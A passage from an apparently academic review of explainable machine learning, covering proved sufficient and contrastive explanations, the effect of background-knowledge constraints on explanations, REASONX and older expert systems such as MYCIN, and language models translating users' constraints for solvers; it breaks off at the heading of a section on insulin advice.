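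The first argument applies to a surrogate for the whole model, but a rule that covers only some of the inputs can be completely true without replacing the model. The proved rules that Marques-Silva and others work with are of this kind. Their precision is 100% under every distribution, so the choice of sample doesn't matter. Proof also avoids the problem in the example about race. A minimal sufficient set can't include a feature that the model ignores, because the set would still be sufficient without it.

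These replies don't answer Rudin's objection when the black box is too large for a proof or the proved rule is too long to read. The objection also applies to REASONX whenever the tree is a surrogate for another model, but if the tree itself makes the decisions, REASONX's regions are true of the model, apart from rounding.

### What readable models cost

Rudin's main example of a readable model is a rule list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

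share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Even readable models may need some explaining. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) show in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that widely used tools learn decision sets whose rules contradict each other or contain redundant conditions. In the Adult Income tree that Izza and colleagues studied, paths had 10.7 tests on average, although 6.8 features were enough to determine the prediction. But that tree had 1,241 nodes, whereas Rudin recommends models with a few rules. A tool can remove redundant conditions, so they are hardly a reason to prefer a black box.

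The more serious dispute is about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this supposed trade-off a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features, and reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, also says that simple, accurate models exist for many real data sets. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise says that complex models aren't always more accurate, but argues that a trade-off appears when the relationship to be learned is complex.

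Recent benchmarks support Rudin on tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real data sets, the black box LightGBM averaged 0.9094 and the explainable boosting machine (EBM) averaged 0.9080. An EBM adds up a curve for each feature and terms for some pairs of features, and users can inspect each part. However, the paper's own more compact models trailed the leaders by an average of between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points across all 40 data sets, a qualification that matters for rules.

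An EBM is readable, but the reader has to add up a set of curves rather than follow a short rule. Using a short rule instead can mean losing more accuracy. In State and colleagues' work on Adult Income, a tree of depth 3 was 80.2% accurate and XGBoost 85.1%. A lender in that position could use the tree and lose about five percentage points of accuracy, or keep XGBoost and explain it with a surrogate that disagrees with it in about 8% of cases. A more accurate readable model might narrow the gap, since nobody designed this tree to compete with XGBoost.

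Results also vary with the task. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBMs ranked above XGBoost but still trailed other black boxes on a collection of regression problems, where the model predicts a number. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) predicts that additive models will lose the most accuracy where the outcome depends on many features acting together.

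*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) evaluated 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best on regression problems. No method was consistently best at classification, and the properties of a data set did little to predict which method would do best. A lender would therefore have to try several methods on its own records. One of Rudin's two policy proposals would similarly require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

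## What does background knowledge change in an explanation?

An explanation can be exactly true of a model and still depend on inputs that never occur. A proved rule has to hold for every combination of feature values, so it may contain a condition that only excludes impossible inputs, such as the winged elephant in Marques-Silva's example. The changed case in a counterfactual may itself be impossible.

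Background knowledge rules out inputs that contradict it. A rule then has to hold for fewer inputs, so it can need fewer conditions. A counterfactual may need more changes, because there are fewer inputs left that could get a different answer.

### Kinds of constraint

State and colleagues count laws of nature and a user's requirements as background knowledge. In the examples below, A is the applicant as they are now and B is the same applicant after the changes.

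| Kind of constraint | Example | As a condition |
|---|---|---|
| A feature that cannot change | Year of birth | B.birthyear = A.birthyear |
| A feature that changes only as a consequence of others | Total debt is card debt plus car loan | B.total = B.card + B.car |
| A feature that changes in one direction | Age cannot fall | B.age ≥ A.age |
| An allowed range | A week has 168 hours | 0 ≤ B.hours ≤ 168 |
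| A user's own requirement | The loan must cover an 8,000 car | B.loan ≥ 8,000 |

All five conditions are linear, so REASONX can use them directly. Without the second one, a program could advise an applicant to cut their total debt by 5,000 without changing any individual debt. An upper limit on grade averages would have ruled out the 8.4 that Wachter and colleagues got for one law student. The last condition instead rules out loans that are possible but no use to this applicant.

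The limit on working hours applies to any applicant, whereas "age cannot fall" limits how one person can change. Only the first kind of constraint can shorten a rule. A 35-year-old can't become 25, but 25-year-olds also apply for loans, so a rule that explains the 35-year-old's refusal must still be true of 25-year-old applicants.

### Sufficient and contrastive sets under a constraint

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, add the knowledge to both of the earlier definitions. Write K(x) for "the knowledge permits input x". A set of features S is now sufficient if

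for every input x: if K(x) and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

A set of features C is contrastive if

there is an input x such that K(x), xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Both sets must again be minimal. The explained case v must also satisfy K. Otherwise, fixing all its features would leave no permitted input, and the first definition would hold for any answer.

The lender approves anyone with an income of at least 3 and a debt of at most 2, and anyone with a guarantor. Without background knowledge, an applicant with an income of 5, a debt of 1 and no guarantor has one sufficient set, {income, debt}, and two contrastive sets, {income} and {debt}. If we know that anyone with an income of at least 5 has a debt of at most 2, an income of 5 is enough for approval, so the only sufficient set is {income}. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3 can't exist, so {debt}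 is no longer contrastive. Lowering the income to 2 still leads to a refusal, so {income} is the only contrastive set.

The duality still holds, because the only minimal set that hits {income} is {income}, in both directions. Yu and colleagues prove that the duality holds in general. The knowledge restricts the inputs in both definitions equally, so the argument for the case without constraints also applies here.

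They also prove that every sufficient set found without background knowledge contains one found with it, and that every contrastive set found with background knowledge contains one found without it. This knowledge can therefore shorten a sufficient set but never lengthen it, while contrastive sets can grow or, like {debt}, disappear.

### Needlessly long reasons

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, had already proved the result about sufficient sets for models with yes-or-no features and two possible answers. In one of their examples, doctors never prescribe drug A together with drug B. A program that doesn't use this fact may give the reason "drug A and not drug B", although "drug A" alone picks out the same patients.

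Gorji and Rubin's method depends on how a program treats the model's answer for an impossible input. The program can keep whatever answer the model gives, which amounts to ignoring the constraint. It can count the input as negative, but this produces the longest reasons for a positive answer, because each reason must then also establish that the case is possible. Gorji and Rubin instead mark the input as "don't care", so that it can't rule out any reason. In symbols, they look for reasons for K → f instead of K ∧ f, where K is the constraint and f is the model's positive answer. Existing programs can do this without modification.

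The method was tested on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries, using the records of 6,945 patients. One patient's path through the tree had five conditions. When the constraints were ignored, four conditions were enough to explain the prediction: the patient was not in the sixth age band, was not in the seventh, and had particular results on two clinical tests. Because everyone belongs to exactly one age band, "in the first age band" can replace both age conditions, which reduces the reason to three conditions. When the program counted impossible patients as negative, the reason had to list every category the patient did *not* belong to.

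The three-condition reason is shorter, but the four-condition reason applies to more patients because it also covers the second to fifth age bands. Gorji and Rubin return both and don't rank them. The lender's rules have the same trade-off once the exact values become ranges. With the new knowledge, "income at least 5" is enough for approval. The older rule, "income at least 3 and debt at most 2", has an extra condition but covers everyone the short rule covers, and also someone with an income of 4 and a debt of 1. The longer rule is more useful to an applicant who wants to know how far their income could fall.

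Knowledge can also increase the number of reasons. For a finished game of tic-tac-toe that X had won, Gorji and Rubin found 8 reasons without constraints, 11 after stating that no square holds both an X and an O, and 46 after adding that the players take turns. One of the 46 is an odd explanation of X's win because it includes no X. It consists of three particular blank squares, including the centre, and an O in the bottom-right corner. The inference is still sound, because the blanks block every line through that corner and O hasn't had enough turns to complete a line elsewhere.

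### Reasons that come from the knowledge, not the model

Suppose a model refuses every applicant without a job and uses no other information. Suppose also that everyone with a job has a tax number. For an applicant with neither, "no tax number" is then a sufficient reason for refusal even though the model never uses tax numbers, because it implies that the applicant has no job.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, use a model of this form and call such reasons superfluous. These reasons undermine one of the main attractions of proof. With background knowledge, a minimal sufficient set can include a feature that the model ignores, so proved explanations no longer escape Rudin's objection about race.

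A reason can count against the answer it explains. In an example adapted from Yu and colleagues, three referees accept a paper by majority vote. Two vote for it and the third votes against. If the third referee votes against a paper only when the other two support it, the third referee's vote against it is a sufficient reason for acceptance.

Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to drop a reason if another covers all the same permitted inputs and more. "No job" covers everyone with no tax number and also unemployed people who have one, so it replaces "no tax number". In the referee example, the background knowledge permits five of the eight voting patterns. The odd reason, the third referee's vote against, covers one of them. The first referee's vote in favour covers that pattern and two others, so it replaces the vote against.

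In another example from Cooper and Amgoud, a model uses only one of its features, and that feature is true exactly when at least about half of the others are. With 11 features, one case has 253 minimal sufficient sets, and the coverage test leaves only the feature that the model uses. The test can't choose between two features that always change together, because reasons based on either one cover the same inputs. Cooper and Amgoud then keep one of the two, which may be the feature that the model ignores.

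Comparing coverage makes the search harder in the worst case. A version that checks each reason only against a sample of inputs takes polynomial time and works with a black box, but its reasons can contradict each other. For example, the reason for classifying a mouse as a mammal might be that it feeds its young on milk, and the reason for classifying an eagle as a non-mammal might be that it lays eggs. These reasons conflict for the platypus, which does both.

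### Learning the constraints from data

For many data sets, nobody has written down the background knowledge, so Yu and colleagues extract it automatically. Their program deletes the outcome column and treats each remaining feature in turn as the outcome to predict. A solver then lists short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the person is married". "If A then B" is logically the same as "if not B then not A", so the program blocks such duplicates as it goes.

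Two of these rules are enough to show how background knowledge changes an explanation. A small model predicts a high income for anyone married. For everyone else, it predicts a low income for men not recorded as husbands and a high income for the rest. It therefore predicts a low income for a separated man recorded as "not in family". Without background knowledge, the sufficient set is {marital status, relationship, sex}, and changing any one of the three reverses the prediction.

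If we add the rules that husbands are married and that men recorded as "not in family" are separated, {relationship, sex} becomes sufficient, because together they determine his marital status. Changing only his marital status to "married" would break the second rule, so a counterfactual that keeps him male must also change his relationship. (The paper uses only the second rule here, but without the first, changing his relationship to "husband" would be enough.) The second rule is true of the six records in the example but not of men in general, since some have never married.

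The full experiment used 24 public data sets in 62 versions, which divided the numerical features into intervals differently. The researchers explained three kinds of model: decision lists (also called rule lists); boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small trees; and binarised neural networks, whose weights take only two values. For each test case, they computed up to 20 of the smallest explanations. The figures below give the average size of the smallest explanation, without and with the extracted rules.

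| Data set | Model | Sufficient set | Contrastive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Decision list | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 |
| Adult Income | Boosted trees | 5.02 → 2.84 | 1.10 → 2.13 |
| Adult Income | Neural network | 7.51 → 3.00 | 1.40 → 2.15 |
| Lending | Decision list | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.00 → 1.41 |
| Lending | Boosted trees | 1.99 → 1.80 | 1.00 → 2.04 |
| Lending | Neural network | 4.36 → 2.49 | 1.35 → 1.90 |

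On Adult Income, background knowledge shrank the sufficient sets by about half. The benefit depends on the model. The boosted trees for lending had little to gain because their explanations were already short. Their contrastive sets doubled in size, which suggests that many of the one-feature changes that had reversed a prediction described people who could not exist under the background rules.

Background knowledge made little difference to running times in absolute terms. The average time to find a sufficient set fell from 2 to 1 milliseconds for decision lists and from 196 to 152 for neural networks. It rose slightly for boosted trees, from 80 to 82, which conflicts with the clear improvement for all three models reported in the paper's text. Contrastive sets took longer to find for every model, and boosted trees had the largest increase, from 97 to 151 milliseconds.

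Yu and colleagues also used the extracted rules to reassess three popular explanation methods: Anchors, LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP score each feature's contribution to a prediction, so they took the features that had pushed towards the prediction as the explanation. An explanation counted as correct if every input that matched it, or every matching input that the rules permitted, received the same prediction.

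| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1% → 31.1% | 38.3% → 60.6% | 8.2% → 47.9% |
| SHAP | 49.5% → 91.7% | 72.9% → 93.8% | 58.9% → 95.0% |
| Anchors | 24.0% → 73.9% | 13.9% → 73.0% | 6.6% → 70.1% |

Both tests used the same explanations, so counterexamples that the rules exclude account for much of these methods' apparent unsoundness. The earlier strict tests of Anchors therefore look too harsh. SHAP scored high partly because its explanations are longer, and a longer list of features is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained unnecessary features.

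The accuracy of the new figures depends on the accuracy of the rules. The program extracted around 2,000 rules per data set, and the average rule was about 99% accurate on data the program hadn't seen. If just under 1% of new cases break each rule, a new case breaks about 18 rules on average, though a few unusual people probably account for most of the violations. An explanation that assumes such people can't exist may be wrong about them.

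For this reason, Yu and colleagues also show which rules an explanation depends on. Their program removes the rules one at a time and restores a rule only if the explanation fails without it. The few that remain can accompany the explanation, as in "approved because your income is 5, given that anyone with an income of at least 5 has a debt of at most 2". A user who knows a counterexample to one of these rules can then reject the explanation.

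Mining rules from data has since become an accepted part of formal explanation, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists it among the field's extensions. *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) uses mined rules to improve both the predictions and the explanations of decision trees and random forests, so a false rule could affect the decision as well as its explanation.

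### Why knowledge can make the search harder

Background knowledge can make a program's work harder, even though it rules out some inputs, because the program has to find out which inputs are permitted. That can be difficult when the constraints are complicated. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) shows how much harder different kinds of knowledge make the search. In its results, "fast" means polynomial time.

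| Task for a decision tree | No knowledge | Krom constraints | Horn constraints | Any constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one minimal sufficient set | Fast | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| Find a smallest contrastive set | Fast | Fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| List all minimal contrastive sets | Fast | Fast | Not possible in polynomial time | Not possible in polynomial time |

If the constraints are arbitrary, finding even one minimal set of either kind is NP-hard for a tree with a single test. A Krom constraint links at most two yes-or-no conditions, as in "an income of at least 40,000 implies an income of at least 30,000". A Horn constraint can have several conditions but only one conclusion, as in "a rectangle that is also a diamond is a square".

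The result is useful in practice because Krom constraints are enough for numerical features. A tree that tests whether income is at least 30,000 and whether it is at least 40,000 treats these as two separate conditions. Without a constraint that the second implies the first, a program could change only the second condition from "no" to "yes" for a refused applicant who earns 20,000. The counterfactual would then be someone who earns at least 40,000 but less than 30,000.

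The statement "a shirt can't be both red and blue" is a Krom constraint because it links only two conditions. A complete list of three or more values, such as "a traffic light is red, yellow or green", links too many conditions to be one. Adding such lists for several features can make the number of smallest contrastive sets grow exponentially.

Other models can be hard to explain even without background knowledge. In *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, Cooper and Marques-Silva studied classifiers that compare a score with a threshold. For one family of these classifiers, a program can explain positive decisions in polynomial time, but it cannot do the same for negative decisions unless P = NP. According to Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, adding a domain theory can make threshold classifiers harder to explain too.

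PyXAI's documentation page *Theories* describes a tool that derives simple constraints from feature types, so a user only has to declare which features are numerical and which are categorical. Experts can supply further knowledge.

### Naming a category in place of its members

An ontology is a formal catalogue of terms and the relations between them, most often "is a kind of". It can shorten a rule without changing which inputs the rule covers. Suppose a rule explaining a hospital's model is "if the patient has type 1, type 2 or gestational diabetes, recommend an eye examination". If an ontology lists these three as the kinds of diabetes, the rule can become "if the patient has diabetes, recommend an eye examination".

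Replacing the three diagnoses with "diabetes" is safe only if they include every diabetes code the hospital uses. Each of the three implies diabetes, so the short rule covers everyone the long rule covers. But if the hospital also has a code for diabetes caused by medication, the short rule covers patients whom the long rule left out. A program has to check the model's output for that fourth code before it can use the category.

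For a table of loan applicants, an ontology of occupations could replace "nurse, pharmacist, paramedic or physiotherapist" with "health worker". If the model treats midwives differently, "health worker other than midwife" may still be shorter than the list, provided the category has many members and few exceptions.

An ontology usually has several levels, so a program also has to choose how general a reason to give. If any kind of diabetes is enough for the recommendation, then "type 2 diabetes" and "diabetes" are both sufficient reasons for a patient with type 2 diabetes. "Metabolic disease" is more general, but it isn't sufficient because some patients with other metabolic diseases don't need the examination. Of the two sufficient reasons, Cooper and Amgoud's coverage test selects "diabetes" because it applies to more patients. In their own example, the test selects "woman" over "pregnant"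 for a model that gives every woman the same answer.

State and colleagues cite a medical tool by Panigutti and colleagues (2020) that uses an ontology at an earlier stage, when it generates artificial patients similar to the patient whose prediction it explains. Two patients with different forms of diabetes can then count as similar even if their records share no diagnosis codes. Using the ontology at this stage affects which rule the tool finds, whereas replacing a list with a category changes only the rule's wording.

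## Should that knowledge be written down as explicit statements?

The fact that age cannot fall can enter an explanation tool as a statement that the user types, as a line of code that discards younger candidates, or through a sample that contains nobody younger. All three can lead to the same counterfactual. REASONX uses statements, and the argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Every explanation rests on assumptions about which inputs count.
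2. The data and the model do not supply all of these assumptions.
3. Users cannot see or dispute an assumption buried in code or in a sampling procedure.
4. People can inspect, change and reuse an explicit statement.

If all four are true, an explanation tool should accept background knowledge as explicit statements.

### What the data and the model leave open

Explanations rely on assumptions about inputs. Anchors depends on the distribution it samples from, and a proof without background knowledge treats every combination of values as possible, though some combinations are usually impossible.

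Records can supply some of the missing knowledge, such as the usual range of ages, but they can't show that a particular applicant has no use for a loan of less than 8,000. Sometimes the data and the model aren't enough to determine which explanation to give. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, studied neural networks whose inputs are yes-or-no features defined in logic, such as whether a molecule has a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. Several logical rules could match a network's predictions equally well near a given case. To choose among them, Srinivasan and colleagues asked experts which concepts were relevant and used the answers like a Bayesian prior, a preference held before seeing the evidence.

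The tool needs this knowledge while it is searching, even if the user already has it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) defines explainability as reasoning applied to transparent insights, which people interpret using their own background knowledge. An applicant who is advised to become ten years younger can ignore the advice, but ignoring it doesn't produce a useful counterfactual. Few people could also work out which conditions in a 12-condition rule only exclude impossible applicants.

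### An assumption hidden in a sample

REASONX itself provides an example of a buried assumption. To build a local surrogate tree, State and colleagues generate artificial cases around the case they want to explain. They vary the continuous features but hold fixed every categorical feature and every ordinal feature (one with ordered levels, such as education). They acknowledge that the resulting explanations assume the fixed features cannot change. They rightly point out that generating the cases is a separate step before REASONX, but a user who sees only the answer cannot know about the assumption.

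Suppose the lender's model is a black box that refuses an applicant with an income of 2, a debt of 1 and no guarantor. Nobody in the neighbourhood has a guarantor, so the local tree can't learn to test for one. It learns to approve people with an income of at least 3 and a debt of at most 2. The applicant asks whether someone with the same income and debt, but with a guarantor, would get the loan. REASONX finds no solution, although the lender would approve that person.

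A query with no solution is conclusive when the tree itself makes the decisions, but here it only reflects the sample. For the same reason, a local tree of this kind would show no dependence on sex even if the black box refused every woman. The fixed features may also help explain why REASONX so often found no counterfactual region for the German borrowers, since most features in those records are categorical.

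If the assumption were written as a statement, the query would include "B.guarantor = A.guarantor", and the applicant could delete it. State and colleagues demonstrate this kind of deletion on their artificial data set, with a case whose two features are 1,100 and 661. When they fix the second feature, the answer changes if the first is above 466 and no higher than 1,004. When they remove that constraint and fix the first feature instead, REASONX finds no solution. Comparing the two results shows a user how much depends on which feature is fixed.

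Explicit statements don't require a logic engine. *ElliCE* (2026) presents a counterfactual search that lets users declare that a feature must not change or must stay within a range. The program enforces these declarations by blocking changes during the search or by discarding candidates beforehand. The declarations are as easy to read as a constraint in REASONX, but each covers only one feature, whereas a linear constraint can also link several, such as a total and its parts.

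### What MYCIN's rules left out

The demand for explicit knowledge is older than current explanation tools. MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics using if-then rules written with medical experts. Doctors could type WHY in response to a question from MYCIN to see the rule the program was trying to apply. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article by Clancey, describes an attempt to teach medical students from these rules. The attempt failed to justify the rules because the program didn't contain the knowledge that made them sensible.

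One rule in MYCIN was against prescribing tetracycline to patients under 8, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN's developers had never recorded this reason, since the program could apply the rule without it.

Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), found the same gap in a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program could report that it had multiplied a dose by 0.75 because of high calcium, but not why high calcium called for a lower dose. Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Programmers could store a written reason beside each piece of code, but if they later changed the code and forgot to update the text, the explanation would be false.

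*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) avoided this problem by generating the program from the reasons. It stored medical facts, such as that high calcium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, separately from principles of treatment. One principle was to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to a danger the drug also causes. An automatic programmer combined the facts and principles into instructions for checking calcium and reducing the dose, and it recorded each step, which XPLAIN then used to justify the advice. Most of the principles written for digitalis could be used for any drug by replacing only the facts, which is good evidence that explicit knowledge is reusable.

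These systems show that "background knowledge" includes both constraints on the possible inputs and the rationale for a rule. MYCIN already had constraints, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, but Clancey found that it lacked the rationale for its rules. Present tools such as REASONX and PyXAI handle constraints, but they have no place for a statement like "people with large debts are more likely to default", because it doesn't exclude any applicant. Clancey's finding is therefore a better argument for giving users a rationale, which many of them want, than for adding constraints.

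The two aren't always easy to separate. One MYCIN rule linked a white blood cell count below 2.5 to three kinds of bacteria. Clancey explains the rule by moving to more general terms: a low count means a weakened immune system, which leaves the patient vulnerable to organisms that normally live in the body, including these three. Much of that explanation is a hierarchy of categories, which an ontology could supply.

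Adding a rationale to a machine-learning model is riskier than it was in XPLAIN. XPLAIN's justifications were true of its program because the program was derived from them. A bank's model is derived from past records, and it might penalise debt only because debt happened to occur alongside something else in those records. Nothing would then keep a stored rationale about default consistent with the model, just as nothing kept the explanatory text Swartout described consistent with the code beside it.

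MYCIN's developers also left some assumptions implicit in its rules. Some rules had the conditions "age is greater than 17" and "the patient is an alcoholic", in that order, so that the program wouldn't ask about a child's drinking. Clancey recommended writing such assumptions as separate rules, but was less sure ten years later. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey asked in what sense a rule about children and alcoholism would be more explicit, since MYCIN didn't understand alcoholism in either case.

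The best reason to write the knowledge down is that people would notice it more easily. A doctor who reads "patients under 18 are not alcoholics" can object that some 16-year-olds are, and can change the statement without touching the diagnostic rules. The doctor is much more likely to overlook the same assumption when it is only implied by the order of two conditions.

### When a constraint hides what the model does

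Explicit constraints can also hide conditions that affect the model's decision. The constraint that high earners have small debts shortened the reason for the lender's approval to "an income of 5". Yet the model would refuse a record with an income of 5, a debt of 4 and no guarantor. Such a record could arrive because the constraint was false or because a clerk mistyped the debt. An auditor who read only the short reason might conclude that the model never checks the debts of high earners.

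The obvious remedy is to show the rule both without and with the constraint. "Income at least 3 and debt at most 2" guarantees approval for every input, and "income at least 5" guarantees it for applicants who satisfy the constraint. *ElliCE* similarly shows the closest counterfactual for a German borrower alongside one that keeps unchangeable features such as age fixed. In REASONX, the user can retract the constraint and ask again. Ten constraints would allow 1,024 combinations, so a tool would probably show one version with all of them and one with none.

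An explicit constraint also lets the user check whether the short reason depends on it, by asking for a refused applicant who fits the reason but violates the constraint. Here the answer includes the record with a debt of 4, which proves that the reason does depend on the constraint. If the assumption were only implicit in a sample, the user wouldn't know which condition to violate.

Constraints learned from biased records could do more harm. Suppose that no woman in the bank's records has an income of 5 or more. A program that mines the records for rules could then produce the rule that everyone with such an income is male. A bias test that changes only an applicant's sex would find no reversed decisions among these men, because the rule excludes women with the same incomes as impossible. The model could therefore pass the test even if it refused every high-earning woman.

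Most people would reject that rule if they read it, but nobody will read all of the roughly 2,000 rules that Yu and colleagues' program extracts from a data set. Writing an assumption down lets people inspect it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Listing only the few rules that a particular explanation depends on, as Yu and colleagues do, is a much more realistic safeguard.

Asking experts for constraints has its own difficulties. Clancey reports that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or answered slowly and tentatively. A bank can write down "age cannot fall" without an expert, but it might need several experts to list which occupations require which qualifications.

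Some knowledge also doesn't fit the required form. Even "anyone with an income of at least 5 has a debt of at most 2" can't be written as a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, because it permits every applicant whose income is below 5 *or* whose debt is at most 2. A REASONX user would have to run one query for each condition and combine the results. Statements with exceptions, such as "few teenagers are alcoholics", are even harder to express, because a linear constraint either permits an input or excludes it. Clancey suggested attaching degrees of certainty to such statements in MYCIN. Schmid, in *Inductive Programming as Approach to Comprehensible Machine Learning* (2018), sees similar weaknesses in systems that learn logical rules, which are brittle and cope badly with noisy data.

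The most serious worry is that knowledge of the world will make an explanation more pleasing but less true of the model. "Income below 30,000" and "age under 35" picked out the same two refused applicants in the imaginary bank's records. A lending expert would call income relevant and age irrelevant, and would be right about that bank's tree. But if a different model had learned the age rule, the same expert would still prefer the income rule, and the explanation would describe sensible lending instead of the model.

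People can be satisfied with a false explanation for a long time. Clancey gives the example of medical students who learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited this explanation, although it remains a good way to remember the rule.

Expert preferences are safer when used only to choose between rules that further queries can't separate. One well-chosen query can separate the income rule from the age rule, so that choice doesn't need an expert. Clancey came to a similar view of MYCIN. In 1993, he wrote that many rationalisations are possible for any rule, and that he should have challenged students to find cases in which the program failed.

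The argument for explicit statements is strongest for limits that are true by definition or by arithmetic. There are few of them, most are linear, and ignoring them produces useless advice. The argument is weaker for regularities that only tend to hold, because enforcing them as constraints can hide important model behaviour. An explanation constrained by such a regularity should always come with its unconstrained version.

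### Causal models and trained generators

Mining rules from data is one alternative to writing them by hand, and it at least produces statements that people can read. A causal model goes further than constraints on which changes are allowed, because it predicts what else would change as a result. If an applicant takes a second job, for example, a causal model could predict the effect on income, working hours and childcare costs. These predictions would improve the advice, but each is another claim that could be wrong. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) notes that the true causal model generally can't be validated. Some earlier work therefore looks for results that hold approximately across several plausible causal models.

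Causal models still consist of assumptions that someone can write down. A generator, by contrast, is a model trained to produce cases that resemble real records, and a search that uses one returns only changed cases that are likely under the generator. The generator can capture patterns that nobody could state, such as the usual mix of debts at each age. But its assumptions are in its weights, where an applicant can't find them, and the search may exclude an applicant with an unusual life as implausible.

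*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes generators and statistical constraints as common ways to produce plausible cases, but favors letting users edit their own case. In one example, a borrower changes the length of the loan and the model's rating becomes "good". The user applies background knowledge without having to state it. However, the model may rate an edited case favorably even if it makes no sense, and filtering out such cases without restricting the user remains an open problem.

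### Language models as translators

Few loan applicants could write a constraint such as "B.age >= A.age", and State and colleagues designed their Python interface for developers. A language model could help by reading the user's wishes and proposing changed cases itself, or by translating the wishes into constraints that a solver then uses to search for cases.

*RealAC* (2025) tested the direct approach by giving OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o prompts that defined a realistic counterfactual, gave the valid range of each feature and listed known causal relations. This makes the knowledge explicit, but a prompt can't guarantee that the language model will respect it. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) adds enforcement by having the decision model check each case that the language model proposes within stated feature constraints. This check guards against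 wrong answers, but a solution may still exist even if the search finds none.

Translation would keep the solver's guarantees. *OPT-Engine* (2026) describes the same division of work in optimisation, where the language model writes the variables, constraints and objective, and a solver computes the answer. Researchers have tested this extensively on business problems, and the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (June 2026) collects the best results.

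| Benchmark | Problems | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt, simple linear problems | 289 | 97.3% |
| IndustryOR, real industrial problems | 100 | 57% |
| RetailOpt-190, many constraints that interact | 190 | 31.1% |

Newer language models may do better. The IndustryOR score is also unreliable, because up to 54% of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong. The survey treats the scores as upper bounds for this reason, although a wrong reference answer can also cause a correct translation to be marked wrong. Applicants' requests, such as "my income can't change", are probably closer to the simple problems than to the retail ones. The user's language may not matter much. *JOR-Bench* (Jinnai, 2026) tested seven models on 1,319 problems in English and Japanese, and average accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the two languages.

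A system could score well on these benchmarks and still make errors that matter for explanations. *ConstraintBench* (2026) points out that translation benchmarks usually compare only the final value of the objective. Suppose the lender requires income plus savings of at least 5, and an applicant with 2 of each says, "My income can't change, and I could never save more than 4." If the translation omits the limit on savings, the nearest counterfactual is still (2, 3), so the benchmark would count the translation as correct. But the counterfactual region becomes "savings at least 3" instead of "savings from 3 to 4". A tool could display the translated constraints for the applicant to confirm, though people are more likely to notice a wrong statement than a missing one.

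Some requests need information that the user hasn't given. "No more debt than most people my age" contains no number, so the translator has to calculate one from records. *NLData2Opt* (2026) tests such problems, and the best score on any type of task was 0.77 out of 1. Other requests can't become constraints, as when an applicant refuses to work nights and the model has no feature for working hours. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) includes goals like this in a test of six models that translate into a planning language. The correct response is a short explanation of why the goal can't be expressed. An explanation tool needs to do the same, because if it silently drops the request or replaces it with a similar one, the applicant gets an answer to a different question.

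Tests of explanation systems have mostly covered simpler requests. In *CoXQL* (2024), none of the language models, which are now old, correctly translated "Top 3 important features for id 3!", which requires filling in several details at once. *SimXAI* (2026) sets a harder test, in which a system must choose the right function and arguments throughout a conversation. REASONX would need this ability too, since its users add and retract constraints during a session.

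## Do people understand and decide better with rules or with examples?

Rules help people name the fact that decided a case. The main direct comparisons with examples haven't shown that rules help people predict a model's answers to new inputs, although rules might be expected to do this better than examples because they cover inputs the user hasn't seen. In one of these comparisons, people caught more of the system's mistakes with examples than with rules.

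Some experiments test whether people can predict the model's answer, others whether they make correct decisions with the model's help, and others how often they follow its advice. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. A loan officer who knows that the imaginary bank's model refuses everyone with an income below 30,000 can predict those refusals perfectly without knowing which of the applicants would have repaid.

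### Advice on insulin

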